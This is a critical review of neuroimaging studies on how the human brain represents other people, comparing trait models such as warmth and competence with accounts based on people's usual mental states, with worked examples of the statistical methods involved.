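The researchers then tested whether activity patterns in each region could distinguish agreeable from disagreeable characters, extraverts from introverts, and each of the four individuals from the others. The design crossed the two traits, so the extraverts were no more agreeable on average than the introverts, and a classifier for one trait could not succeed by detecting the other. In the results below, a higher t value means that classification from a region's activity was more successful relative to the uncertainty in the estimate.

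| What the patterns distinguished | Region | t |
|---|---|---|
| agreeable or disagreeable | dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | 5.56 |
| agreeable or disagreeable | left lateral temporal cortex | 4.15 |
| extraverted or introverted | posterior cingulate cortex | 3.18 |
| which of the four characters | medial prefrontal cortex | 4.32 |
| which of the four characters | dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | 4.22 |

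Activity in the medial prefrontal region was also correlated with activity in the regions that represented individual traits. Hassabis and colleagues concluded that the medial prefrontal cortex combines trait information into a "personality model" of each individual, which people use to predict behaviour. The results fit this account, but correlated activity does not show the direction in which information passes between regions.

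Freeman and Stolier (2014), in *The medial prefrontal cortex in constructing personality models*, question whether the patterns represented traits at all. Volunteers may simply have disliked the cold and aloof characters, or imagined the extraverts in a better mood, and either reaction would let a classifier tell the characters apart. Freeman and Stolier are also suspicious that the two traits appeared in different regions, since earlier work had suggested a single region for many traits. (Their summary swaps the regions for the two traits, and the table above follows the original data.) This argument is not very strong, because a brain need not keep all its trait knowledge in one place. But their main objection stands. Agreeable people are easier to like, and an experiment with only two levels of agreeableness and two characters at each level can hardly separate the trait from the liking.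 The identity result has a further weakness because the four characters had different names and faces, so a region could distinguish them without representing anything about their personalities.

Agreeableness is close to warmth, but extraversion is not competence, so this experiment leaves half of the question open.

### Repetition suppression and competence

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *The neural representation of competence traits*, looked for a representation of competence with a technique that doesn't need multivoxel patterns. It relies on repetition suppression, which means that a brain region usually responds less to something it has just responded to. If a region responds less to the second of two different items, it probably represents something they have in common, and researchers can identify it by varying what the items share.

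Twenty-one volunteers in China read pairs of sentences. The second sentence of a pair implied that someone was competent or incompetent, as in "Tolvan ranked first in the Physics exam". The sentence before it was about a different person and came in three kinds:

- same trait: Calpo got an A from a teacher
- opposite trait: Fatys got fired twice in a week
- no trait: Wepis felt a fresh breeze

After each pair of sentences, volunteers judged whether a trait word fitted the second person. The invented names and events were all different, so the trait was the main thing two sentences could share.

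Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex) and the precuneus fell more from the first sentence to the second when the first implied a trait than when it did not. The drop was about as large when the two sentences implied opposite traits as when they implied the same trait. Ma and colleagues infer that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex represents the concept of competence, regardless of how competent a person is.

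This rules out the simplest explanation based on valence. Getting fired is bad and coming first in an exam is good, so a region that distinguished good news from bad should have shown a renewed response to Tolvan. The region might instead respond to anything worth evaluating, good or bad. Ma and colleagues argue against this, citing an earlier experiment in which suppression for people's good or bad traits did not extend to the good or bad features of objects.

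The choice of comparison is a bigger problem. The control sentences implied no trait, so the region may respond to any judgment of character rather than to competence in particular. To rule this out, a sentence about warmth would have to produce less suppression than a sentence about competence. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study from their group in which a sentence about competence did suppress the response to a later sentence about warmth. The location of the response doesn't separate the two traits either, because the peak for competence lies about 3 millimetres from the peak the group had found for warmth in other volunteers, which is less than the width of one voxel in this scan. Ma and colleagues accept that their design can't show whether the region holds separate codes for warmth and competence or a single code for traits.

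The p-values of less than 0.001 for the extra suppression are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers measured the effect at spots in the brain that they had selected for showing it.

The result doesn't fit well with the idea of a person space. In an encoding model, a dimension is useful only if people at its two ends evoke different activity. If the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responds the same way to Tolvan and Fatys, its activity reflects that ability is at issue but not how able each of them is. However, the study may have missed a difference. The suppression was slightly weaker after opposite traits, and a study of 21 people could easily miss a small effect. Repetition suppression also averages over a whole region, where some voxels may respond more to clever people and others to foolish ones. Ma and colleagues recommend pattern analysis as the next step.

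### Twenty acquaintances and sixty celebrities

By then, Mark Thornton and Jason Mitchell at Harvard were analysing brain patterns for real people and testing whole theories of person perception instead of single traits. Their two experiments gave very different results.

| | Acquaintances | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 whom the volunteer knew | 60, the same for every volunteer |
| Task | imagine the person in a setting | judge whether a statement fits the person |
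| Method | RSA | encoding models |
| Support for trait dimensions | tentative at best | well above chance for every theory |

In the first experiment, volunteers imagined friends, relatives and co-workers in six everyday settings, such as a beach, a restaurant and a doctor's waiting room. If a brain region shows similar patterns for the same friend at the beach and in a waiting room, the similarity must come from the friend rather than the setting. Thornton reports such patterns in parts of the medial and lateral prefrontal cortex, the medial parietal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. Of these regions, only the medial parietal cortex also carried information about the setting.

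The two researchers then asked which people evoked similar patterns. The volunteers' own judgments of how similar the people were predicted this, as did how vividly and accurately the volunteers felt they had imagined each one. Warmth and competence did not clearly predict it, and neither did the other established theories. The patterns therefore held some information about how acquaintances differ that the trait scores did not capture. For example, two colleagues may seem alike mainly because both are colleagues. The vividness result suggests that part of the similarity had nothing to do with what the people were like.

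For the second experiment, Thornton and Mitchell wanted famous people who were widely known but as varied as possible. Thornton explains in *Celebrities on the Brain* that they chose 60 by combining surveys with text from Wikipedia biographies. Only 10 were women, which Thornton attributes to biases in whom people know about. On each trial, a name appeared, followed half a second later by a statement and a scale from 1 to 5. For example, volunteers might rate how much Bill Nye, an American science presenter, would like to learn karate. Few could know the answer, so they had to rely on their general impression of him.

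The experiment compared four existing theories, which Kim, Young and Anzellotti (2022) also use as a starting point:

- the Big Five personality traits
- the stereotype content model, which consists of warmth and competence
- a model of mind perception, which consists of agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel)
- a model of how people judge faces, which consists of trustworthiness and dominance

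Thornton and Mitchell also combined the features of all four theories into a fifth model with three dimensions, which they named power, valence and sociality. All five models reconstructed the activity patterns well above chance. The four existing theories scored about the same, and the combined model did best, at about two thirds of the noise ceiling.

### Predicting new people and new brains

The researchers tested the models by cross-validation, which means fitting a model on one part of the data and scoring it on another. In cross-validation over people, they might leave out Justin Bieber, fit the weights on the other 59 celebrities and predict Bieber's pattern from his warmth and competence scores. Because the model was fitted without Bieber's data, a prediction that resembled his actual pattern would show that the model had captured something general about how activity changes with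 warmth and competence.

Cross-validation over participants leaves out volunteers instead. Researchers fit the weights on some people's brain activity and predict the activity of others. If this works, the relation between dimensions and voxels is roughly the same across people. The models passed both tests. According to Thornton, they could predict a reader's brain activity better than chance without any data from that reader.

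These tests protect against fitting noise, but not against a dimension that stands in for something else. If the powerful celebrities on the list were mostly politicians, a model with a power dimension would predict a new politician's pattern quite well, even if the brain responded to profession and not to power. Fame could cause the same problem. Thornton reports that activity in several regions increases with a person's fame, so any dimension that correlated with fame would seem to explain some of that increase.

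But not every attribute fits the brain patterns. Partly as a joke, Thornton tested the celebrities' "Bacon number", the number of films needed to link someone to the actor Kevin Bacon. Its correlation with pattern similarity was 0.18, and shuffling the data produced a correlation that strong 23 percent of the time. This was a weak test because it used only 48 celebrities and compared each with a single reference person. Comparing warmth and competence with a dimension like fame or profession, which volunteers might have in mind, would be a harder test.

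### Why the scores don't single out warmth and competence

The success of the stereotype content model looks like good news for warmth and competence until one notices that its competitors did about as well. Part of the reason is mathematical. An encoding model estimates its own weights, so it can't distinguish between two theories whose dimensions are combinations of each other. Take a voxel that responds to people according to

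0.1 × warmth + 0.3 × competence

Now replace the two dimensions with "goodness" (warmth plus competence) and "tilt" (warmth minus competence). The voxel's response is equally well described by

0.2 × goodness − 0.1 × tilt

For someone with a warmth of 6 and a competence of 5, the first formula gives 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1 and the second gives 2.2 − 0.1 = 2.1. The formulas give the same result for every possible person and, with other weights, for every possible voxel. The two theories would therefore get identical encoding scores, even though the brain represents warmth and competence under one theory and neither as such under the other. Encoding scores alone can't show whether the brain keeps warmth and competence separate.

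Theories of person perception overlap heavily, though they are not exact recombinations of each other. Kim and colleagues asked people how similar pairs of strangers were overall, and predicted the answers from the strangers' differences on 13 traits. Together the traits explained 79 percent of the variance. Warmth had a weight of 0.273 and agreeableness a weight of 0.254. Their standard errors were about 0.06 each, compared with 0.017 for extraversion. Large standard errors are typical when two predictors are highly correlated, because the regression can't separate their effects. When the researchers added names and faces to the descriptions, the partial correlation for warmth rose from 0.021 to 0.146, while the one for trustworthiness fell from 0.105 to −0.014. The study measured judgments, not brain activity, but the same overlap would affect any attempt to choose between warmth, agreeableness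 and trustworthiness using brain activity.

In *Trait knowledge forms a common structure across social cognition*, Stolier, Hehman and Freeman (2020) argue that people learn which traits tend to go together, for instance that kind people are usually honest, and apply these expectations to faces, acquaintances and social groups alike. On this view, several theories arrive at much the same dimensions because people's beliefs about traits have much the same structure in all these cases. Warmth and competence would be a convenient way to describe that structure, without the special evolutionary status that Fiske and colleagues give them.

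The synthesis did best, which Thornton calls unsurprising because it draws on the features of all four theories. It seems to have done better because it covered the shared space more fully. Having more dimensions doesn't alone explain its lead, since the Big Five has five dimensions but did no better than the theories with two and worse than the synthesis, which has three.

Two thirds of the ceiling is a good score, but if accuracy is measured as a correlation, a model with that score explains only (2/3)² = 44 percent of the variance that any model could explain. Thornton also considers the two thirds "something of an overestimate." The ceiling leaves out whatever is particular to one volunteer's view of Bill Nye, and such personal views probably matter more for a sister or a friend.

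### Are friends different from celebrities?

The gap between the two experiments could mean that people use trait dimensions for public figures but know their friends more richly. Thornton allows for this but attributes much of the gap to method. The second experiment had more data, per volunteer and in total, and its trait scores were more reliable because they came from large samples of online raters.

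A hypothetical example shows how much reliability and method could matter. Suppose activity in some region correlates 0.5 with people's true warmth, for both friends and celebrities. One person's rating of a friend might have a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40 percent of its variance reflects real differences and the rest is error. The observed correlation would then be 0.5 × √0.4 = 0.32. Averaging 30 equally good raters increases the reliability to 0.95 and the observed correlation to 0.49. The first experiment also used RSA, which understates such relations further. For bell-shaped scores, a correlation of 0.32 between the scores becomes a correlation of only about 0.32² = 0.10 between squared distances. The same brain activity could therefore produce a correlation of 0.10 with the first experiment's methods and 0.49 with the second's.

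*Person Knowledge Is Independently Encoded by Allocentric and Egocentric Reference Frames* (Chavez, Guthrie and Kapustka, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication of the first experiment since 2024, though its design differs. The 108 participants came from 20 real groups. According to Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists uncover a fascinating fact about social thinking in the brain*, these were student clubs, work teams and circles of friends, each with six members who rated one another and themselves on traits related to warmth and competence. In the scanner, participants saw a group member's name with a word such as "happy" or "clumsy" and decided whether the word applied.

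Members whom a volunteer had rated as similar to each other evoked more similar patterns in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex and the lateral orbitofrontal cortex (above the eyes). So trait ratings can predict brain patterns for real acquaintances, and people probably don't use trait dimensions only for celebrities. But each volunteer thought about only five other people, which gives ten pairs, so the evidence depends on combining data from many volunteers. A measure of overall similarity also doesn't show whether warmth and competence each contribute, or whether agreeableness and dominance would have predicted the patterns equally well.

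A volunteer's own ratings matched their brain patterns more closely than the group's average ratings did, which complicates the explanation based on better ratings. If random error in individual ratings had been the main problem, averaging should have helped. Instead, it apparently removed real information about how that volunteer saw the others. Averaging is less of a problem for celebrities because Thornton describes averaging the brain patterns across volunteers too, which makes averaged ratings the natural match. Better ratings may explain part of the celebrity experiment's success, but adding more raters would not necessarily have made the experiment with acquaintances succeed.

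The tasks may matter just as much. In both experiments with clear results, volunteers made a judgment about the person, such as whether "clumsy" fits a friend or whether a celebrity would like karate. In the experiment with tentative results, volunteers pictured someone at the beach, which they can do without considering whether the person is kind or capable. If traits organise the patterns mainly when the task calls for a judgment of character, the results would differ even with perfect data, and fame would have little to do with the difference.

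There is still some reason to think that patterns for friends contain more. Thornton's dissertation, *The Neural Organization of Social Knowledge* (2017), describes both coarse and fine-grained patterns for acquaintances. The smoothing and averaging used in the celebrity analysis preserve mainly the coarse ones. But people who know the same person share part of the pattern for that person, beyond the person's appearance. Dartmouth's *How Shared Neural Codes Help Us Recognize Familiar Faces* (2021) describes an experiment in which a classifier used other people's brain activity to identify the face a volunteer was looking at. For faces that volunteers knew only by sight, this worked only in visual areas. For people they knew personally, it also worked in the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus. The shared part of the pattern could reflect the person's traits, but it could also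 reflect their job or role in the group.

The differences in measurement and task seem enough to explain most of the gap, but there may still be a smaller difference between friends and celebrities. To measure it, researchers would have to ask the same volunteers the same questions about both, with the same number of trials for each.

### From people to mental states

Thornton and Mitchell also tested whether their trait models, fitted to brain patterns for celebrities, could predict the patterns for mental states such as happiness, anger and planning in the group's earlier experiment. They gave each state a position on the same dimensions as the celebrities, then applied the voxel weights estimated from the celebrities. They did not re-estimate these weights, so the predictions used no brain data on mental states.

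Only the synthesis and the stereotype content model succeeded in the transfer. This is the best evidence in these experiments for preferring warmth and competence to the other three established theories, which had predicted the celebrities' patterns about equally well, but it is unclear how strong that evidence is. A dimension such as conscientiousness may fail simply because it makes little sense to ask how conscientious anger is, which would reflect the word's meaning rather than how the brain works. The synthesis also succeeded, so the transfer does not favour warmth and competence over the synthesis's dimensions of power, valence and sociality.

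The result does show that patterns for people and states have something in common, and the dissertation calls the space "partially-shared". Thornton gives the example of a habitually positive person, whose pattern should resemble the pattern for a positive state such as relaxation. Valence probably accounts for some of the overlap, since both people and states can be good or bad. But the overlap would also arise if the brain built its pattern for Bill Nye by adding up the patterns for curiosity, excitement and his other usual states. *Neural representations of situations and mental states are composed of sums* applies this account to the same celebrities.

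## Are people represented by traits or by their usual mental states?

People might describe Bill Nye by his traits, as intelligent and warm, or by his usual mental states, as often curious and seldom angry. Traits hardly change over the years. Everyone is curious or angry at times, so only the frequency of these states is characteristic of Nye. Thornton and colleagues propose that the brain relies mainly on such frequencies to represent people. In their summed-state account, the activity pattern for a person is the sum of the patterns for mental states, each weighted by how often the perceiver thinks the person is in that state.

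One argument that people are represented by their usual mental states is that states are easier to observe than traits. A tone of voice can reveal that someone is angry, but it takes many observations in different situations to learn that the person is irritable. States also help with immediate predictions, since angry people tend to fight and tired people tend to rest. There is some independent evidence that people pay attention to states. Kruse (2022), in *Spontaneous State Inferences*, argues from three series of experiments that people infer mental states from behaviour at least as much as they infer traits. But what people notice in a single act may not be what they remember about the person.

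### The sum, worked by hand

The account amounts to one formula:

pattern(person) = Σ_s w_s × pattern(s)

Here w_s is the weight of state s for that person, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose there are only two states and three voxels, and perceivers think Ann is curious 60 percent of the time and angry 40 percent, while Ben is curious 40 percent of the time and angry 60 percent.

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 |
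|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Anger | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Ann, reconstructed | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Ben, reconstructed | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Ann, measured | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben, measured | 4 | 6 | 1 |

For Ann's first voxel, the sum is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8. Her reconstructed pattern correlates 0.96 with her measured pattern, but it also correlates 0.87 with Ben's. Most of the fit comes from what Ann's and Ben's patterns share, a strong response in the first two voxels and a weak one in the third. Only the difference of 0.09 is specific to Ann, so that difference is the relevant measure in a real test.

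### A test with separate groups of volunteers

For the test, Thornton and colleagues reused the scans of 29 volunteers thinking about 60 celebrities. They took the patterns for mental states from the 20 people who had judged 60 states in 2016 and from 28 Princeton volunteers who rated how strongly a scenario would evoke one of 15 of those states. The three groups did different tasks, and no participant knew that the researchers would later combine the data.

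The weights came from more than 1,300 online raters, who marked on a line whether each celebrity experiences more or less of a state. For Nye, patience had a weight of 0.086, embarrassment 0.077 and trance 0.07. If these weights belong to the set of 15 states, as their size suggests, equal weights would have been 0.067, so even patience counted only about 30 percent more than the average state. With weights this even, the reconstructions for different celebrities must look much alike, and the right person's reconstruction should not do much better than a wrong person's.

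The researchers correlated each reconstruction with the measured pattern for the same celebrity, then subtracted its average correlation with the other 59. The gain was 0.021 with the 60-state data and 0.036 with the 15-state data. These gains were small but consistent across volunteers, averaging 0.81 and 1.18 standard deviations above zero, respectively. If gains follow a bell curve, about 79 and 88 percent of volunteers would have a positive gain. The gain may have been larger with the 15-state data because each state appeared 60 times, compared with 16 times in the older experiment, which makes the patterns less noisy.

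So scans of people thinking about patience and embarrassment contain information about how other people's brains respond to Bill Nye in particular. But this could happen even if the brain doesn't add up states. Suppose that state patterns differ only in valence. The weighted sums for Nye and Justin Bieber then differ only in the average valence of their usual states. If the brain also represents people as more or less positive, each sum will match the right person better than the other. Such a shared code is quite likely, because two trait models fitted to the celebrities could also predict the patterns for mental states.

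Thornton and colleagues have evidence against a related objection, that the sums work only because some states are really traits. States that seemed more trait-like or longer-lasting contributed more to the accuracy of the reconstructions, but the researchers could also reconstruct people from the briefest and least trait-like states, such as ecstasy. States that reveal a lot about someone's traits contributed less. These results make it unlikely that volunteers were judging traits when they thought about states, but they don't rule out a shared code for valence, because ecstasy is extremely positive.

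### States against traits on five measures

The researchers then compared the state account with the best trait model from the celebrity study, whose three dimensions are power, valence and sociality. They used each to predict how similar each pair of celebrities should be. For the state account, they correlated the two celebrities' lists of 60 frequency ratings. For the trait model, they measured the distance between the two celebrities on the three dimensions. This comparison tests only which ratings are more informative, since it doesn't use summed brain patterns.

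The researchers measured the actual similarity between celebrities in five ways. Three were the similarity of brain patterns, direct ratings of how alike two celebrities are, and the overlap in vocabulary between their Wikipedia biographies. The other two were the choices and reaction times from an online task in which 103 people saw three names at a time and chose which of two celebrities was more like the third.

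| Measure | States | Traits | States beyond traits | Traits beyond states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain patterns | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Similarity ratings | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Biographies | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Choices (odds) | 2.56 | 2.39 | 1.93 | 1.63 |
| Reaction times | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The last two columns show what each theory explains after accounting for the other. For choices, a value of 1 would mean no relation. States did better than traits on every measure. For biographies and reaction times, traits added nothing reliable to what states explained.

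Traits did add something for the other three measures, and the two theories were close on choices. Thornton and colleagues point out that, on their own, the trait results would look like strong support for trait theories. They suggest that traits may be useful for talking about people, since "warm" is quicker to say than a list of percentages.

### How 0.10 can mean 70 percent

Thornton and colleagues also estimate that summed states account for 70.2 percent of the reliable neural variance in how people are represented. This is far more than the 1 percent obtained by squaring the correlation of 0.10, because the 70.2 percent is estimated for all the volunteers together and corrected for noise. The correlation is an average over single volunteers, each of whom provides very noisy data.

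The correction goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who showed in 1904 that measurement error shrinks correlations, as Thornton explains in *fMRI and correlation attenuation*. *From sound to source*, a study of how people and computer models recognise everyday sounds, applies it to voxel responses in this form:

variance explained = (observed correlation)² / (reliability of data × reliability of prediction)

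Suppose that the predictions are perfectly reliable but that only 1.42 percent of the variance in one volunteer's similarities is signal. A theory that correlates 0.10 with these similarities explains 0.10²/0.0142 = 70 percent of the signal. Averaging the similarities over 29 such volunteers would raise their reliability to about 0.29, because noise that differs between volunteers partly cancels. The same theory would then have these correlations:

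- 0.10 with one volunteer's similarities
- 0.45 with the average of 29 volunteers
- 0.84 with similarities free of noise, and 0.84² is 70 percent

The reliability value here is hypothetical, chosen to fit the two published figures. The real value is probably higher, because the team took its correction from the 2016 study of mental states, where the correction also compensated for RSA's tendency to underestimate how well a theory fits.

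A corrected figure is only as accurate as the reliability estimate used to calculate it. With the same observed correlation of 0.10, a reliability of 0.012 would give 83 percent and a reliability of 0.018 would give 56 percent. Reporting 70.2 percent to one decimal place therefore implies more precision than the method is likely to have.

The researchers analyzed only the 10,216 voxels that responded most reliably to the celebrities. Thornton tested this kind of selection on simulated data by averaging the ten most reliable of 1,000 noisy copies of a variable. This raised the variable's correlation with a second variable when the two were truly related, but created no correlation when they weren't, so the selection is fair to both theories. It does narrow the meaning of the 70.2 percent, which is a share of what volunteers have in common in the voxels where they agree most.

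These corrections matter less for comparing the two theories, since both were tested against the same noisy data. If the trait and state ratings were about equally reliable, traits explain roughly half as much of the neural variance as states do, because (0.07/0.10)² = 0.49.

### Does the state account win by being richer?

The state account uses 60 numbers for each celebrity, while the trait model uses three. As with Skerry and Saxe's 38 features, the longer list has no automatic advantage, because the researchers fitted no weights to the individual states.

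But a longer list has a legitimate advantage, because 60 ratings can capture facts that three cannot, such as that an athlete is often exhausted. Thornton and colleagues report that the state-based theory also scored better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises models for extra parameters. That penalty does not remove the longer list's advantage, because each theory entered the calculation as a single similarity score, however many ratings the score was based on.

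The most relevant check replaced the three trait dimensions with all 13 traits that online raters had scored. States still performed better than traits, as they did when the researchers gave the three dimensions different weights. Thornton and colleagues conclude that the number of traits does not explain the result. The check does show that PCA had not discarded information that would have let traits outperform states. It is weaker evidence that the number of traits doesn't matter, because 13 is still far fewer than the 60 states and the 13 traits overlap heavily. A fairer test would use 60 varied traits, or compare the 13 traits with many random sets of 13 states.

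The direct test gives the state account some support here, since sums of only 15 states also worked, but it included no trait model for comparison. The similarity formulas for the two theories also differed. Unlike a distance, a correlation between two lists ignores whether one celebrity has higher ratings overall, and this difference could account for part of the gap.

It is also unclear how different the two kinds of rating are. Few raters can have seen Bill Nye embarrassed, so they may have inferred how often he feels that way from their general impression of his character. Thornton and colleagues acknowledge that people probably know more about celebrities' traits than about their states. They think this makes the test harder for their account, but it also makes the frequency ratings more likely to be partly trait ratings in another form. They also accept that if a trait is any enduring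 feature of a person, being often curious is itself a trait. The two lists then differ in that some traits, such as trustworthiness, have no matching state.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. A large set of specific ratings of how someone usually feels and thinks predicts brain activity better than a small set of general ratings of character, but the experiments haven't established that this is because the specific ratings describe states. They also don't show whether the result holds for friends and relatives, for whom the evidence on traits was already mixed.

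Some knowledge about people concerns neither traits nor mental states. Thornton and colleagues mention a friend's birthday and memories of particular events. Aglinskas and Fairhall (2023), in *Similar representation of names and faces in the network for person perception*, found that brain responses to different kinds of knowledge about people fell into three groups, which were memories (including biographical facts as well as events), traits and names.

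### Sums of actions

If the brain represents a person as a sum of mental states, it might represent those states as sums of actions, which are easier to observe. In the preregistered 2024 study *Neural representations of situations and mental states are composed of sums*, Thornton and Tamir tested whether the brain's patterns for mental states and situations are sums of its patterns for actions. For example, the pattern for anger would be a sum in which fighting has a large weight.

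The 28 volunteers judged how likely it was that two things would go together, such as being at a funeral and dancing. The study used 60 situations, 60 mental states and 60 actions, and 900 online raters supplied the weights for combining brain patterns. The researchers never compared patterns from the same trials, since those could match just because they shared data. For example, when they added up actions to reconstruct a situation, they took the action patterns from trials that paired actions with states, and the situation patterns from trials that paired situations with states.

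| Patterns added up | Patterns reconstructed | Gain for the right item | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| actions | situations | 0.0017 | 0.043 |
| actions | mental states | 0.0016 | 0.039 |
| mental states | situations | 0.00016 | 0.97 |
| mental states | actions | 0.0018 | 0.033 |
| situations | actions | 0.0011 | 0.37 |
| situations | mental states | −0.00011 | 1.00 |

The researchers registered the hypotheses in the first three rows in advance. The data supported two of them, but states did not sum to situations. The other rows show exploratory tests of the reverse sums.

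The successful gains are less than a tenth the size of those for people in 2019. Noise is probably part of the reason. Each pattern came from only five trials, and the researchers added up each volunteer's own patterns, whereas in 2019 they first averaged the state patterns over a whole group. The pandemic also stopped the scanning before they reached their target of 34 volunteers. Thornton and Tamir describe the sums as far from perfect reconstructions.

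They nevertheless suggest a hierarchy in which the brain builds representations of states from those of actions, and representations of people from those of states. The reversed sums make this doubtful, because states reconstructed actions about as well as actions reconstructed states. We would expect this result if things that occur together have similar patterns. If the pattern for rage is similar to the pattern for shouting, each will help to reconstruct the other, even if the brain builds neither from the other.

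An exploratory representational similarity analysis (RSA) supports this reading. Items that often go together had more similar patterns for all three pairings, including situations and states, for which the sum had failed. Two kinds of pattern can therefore be related even when the sum fails. The failure also isn't strong evidence that states and actions relate differently to situations, since the successful result for actions was close to the significance threshold.

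Further analyses suggest that each state involves many actions. The best reconstructions used about 40 percent of the 60 actions for a state and about 44 percent for a situation. Very likely actions had disproportionately large weights, while the least likely ones had negative weights. For example, part of a funeral's pattern may come from the fact that people are unlikely to dance there. If the same holds for people, a simple sum of Nye's usual states would miss the information in the states he rarely experiences.

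### Sixty weights, but how many dimensions?

The 60 frequency ratings may overlap so much that a few components would summarise them. The state account's better performance is therefore evidence that power, valence and sociality leave something out, but a different set of three or four dimensions might capture most of what they miss. Rationality is a plausible candidate, since it helps to organise mental states and has no obvious counterpart in the trait model. A PCA of the ratings would show how many components the state account needs to keep outperforming the trait account.

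For the sums of brain patterns, the mathematics gives a more definite answer. Suppose that the three dimensions of the 3d Mind Model fully determine the pattern for each mental state:

pattern(s) = b₀ + b₁ × rationality + b₂ × social impact + b₃ × valence

Because a person's weights add up to 1, the weighted sum is

pattern(person) = b₀ + b₁ × average rationality + b₂ × average social impact + b₃ × average valence

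where the averages run over the person's usual states. All 60 weights affect the result only through these three averages. Adding up points in a three-dimensional space never leads out of it, so the summed-state account would make person space exactly as low-dimensional as the space of mental states. Since the three dimensions explained over 80 percent of the reliable variance for states in the group's 2020 study, *People represent mental states in terms of rationality*, any further dimensions of person space would have to come from the remaining fifth or less.

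Someone who is always mildly content, with a valence of 1, has the same average valence as someone who is overjoyed (3) half the time and gloomy (−1) the other half. If their averages for rationality and social impact also match, the formula gives them identical patterns, even though people who know them could easily tell them apart. Researchers could test this prediction by scanning volunteers while they think about moody and even-tempered acquaintances with the same averages. If the patterns differed, either the brain does more than add up states or its patterns for states have more than three dimensions that matter.

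## Are the dimensions separate axes, and does the brain use them as a map?

Averaging a person's usual states along rationality, social impact and valence treats these dimensions as coordinates, so that one can change while the others stay the same. Trait theories treat warmth and competence the same way. But psychologists can plot people on a plane even if the brain has no such axes. The brain might instead sort people into a few types, such as "kind but helpless", and represent each type with its own pattern of activity. Even if the brain does have separate axes, it might not use them to infer anything.

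### Two axes or four types?

Collins, Zhu and Rateau (2024), in *The neural representation of stereotype content*, tested whether warmth and competence are separable. Thirty-six French speakers judged social groups such as nurses, accountants and the homeless while electroencephalography (EEG) recorded their brains' electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG locates activity poorly but tracks it millisecond by millisecond. On each trial, a group's name appeared with a silhouette for 750 milliseconds, followed by an adjective such as "competent" or "warm". Participants then rated how far French society sees a member of that group that way.

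The researchers had chosen 20 groups from the four corners of the plane (high or low warmth, high or low competence) and left out groups with middling scores. They assigned the groups to these four clusters separately for each volunteer, because people disagreed about some of them. For example, most saw feminists as competent but not warm, while some saw them as both.

Collins and colleagues then used RSA to compare patterns of voltage across 127 electrodes. From about 200 to 600 milliseconds after the name appeared, patterns were more similar between two sets of trials from the same cluster than between two sets from clusters that shared neither warmth nor competence. More surprisingly, patterns from clusters that shared only warmth or only competence were no more alike than patterns from clusters that shared neither.

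Two separate axes predict a different result. If warmth and competence contribute separately to the pattern, each cluster can be given a score of +1 or −1 on each axis. Multiplying two clusters' scores on each axis and adding the products gives their expected similarity. Adding a cluster's warmth and competence scores instead gives its position on a single good–bad axis, which is 2 for the best cluster, −2 for the worst and 0 for the two mixed ones. If the brain represents the clusters as four unrelated types, each cluster should be similar only to itself.

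| Clusters compared | Two separate axes | One good–bad axis | Four unrelated types |
|---|---|---|---|
| same cluster | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| only warmth or only competence in common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| neither in common | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Each row shows the average over all its pairs of clusters. Anything common to all trials, such as reading a word on a screen, raises every row equally, so only the differences between rows matter. Both theories with axes predict that the middle row will be halfway between the other two. In the EEG data, the middle row was level with the bottom one, as the theory of four types predicts.

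Collins and colleagues conclude that the brain does not separate warmth and competence into two axes, but their result could come from the group names alone. To measure similarity within a cluster, they split its trials into random halves, so a name such as "nurses" would normally appear in both halves, while different clusters share no names. If each name evoked its own pattern for any reason, including its spelling, the same result would appear even if the brain represented neither warmth nor competence. Putting different groups in the two halves would show whether the similarity extends beyond the names.

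The volunteers' ratings provide separate evidence. People tend to pull each judgment towards the one before it, an effect called serial dependence. The effect is strongest when the two items are alike. Collins and colleagues divided the average distance between successive ratings by the average distance between ratings further apart in time. A ratio below 1 means successive ratings were pulled together.

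| Two successive groups | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| same cluster | 0.87 | 0.82–0.92 |
| alike only on the quality being rated | 0.94 | 0.86–1.01 |
| alike only on the other quality | 0.95 | 0.88–1.00 |
| alike on neither | 0.97 | 0.91–1.03 |

The second ratio was reliably higher than the first, which is fair evidence against complete independence. If the axes were fully separate, a group's competence would not affect how people rate its warmth, and the two ratios would be equal. However, the intervals are too wide to rule out an effect of likeness on one quality, because both middle intervals include 0.92, the value halfway between the first row and the last.

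Warmth and competence can be correlated across real people or groups and still have separate patterns in the brain, just as height and weight are correlated but can be measured separately. The correlation across groups is often negative. As an example, Collins and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated a working woman as warmer but less competent when her CV mentioned children. They also cite a proposal that the relation is curved, with groups of average competence seeming warmest. Their own experiment cannot show how the two are correlated, because it deliberately included all four combinations of high and low warmth and competence.

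### Is it mostly good against bad?

The EEG comparison also can't distinguish two axes from a single good–bad axis, because both predict the same averages. The difference would appear only in particular pairs of groups. If there were a single good–bad axis, groups seen as competent but cold should evoke much the same pattern as groups seen as warm but incompetent, because their good and bad points cancel.

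*Brain-wide representation of social knowledge* tested a good–bad dimension more directly, using fMRI. Thirty volunteers listened to definitions of 36 traits, such as "She has no manners and speaks without respect for others" for rudeness. After each definition, they had two seconds to imagine someone they knew, or knew of, behaving that way. Half the traits were socially desirable and half were not. Independently of desirability, half the definitions mentioned emotions and half did not, a contrast the researchers call affect. Affect is not the same as valence, since cheerful and cruel both count as affective.

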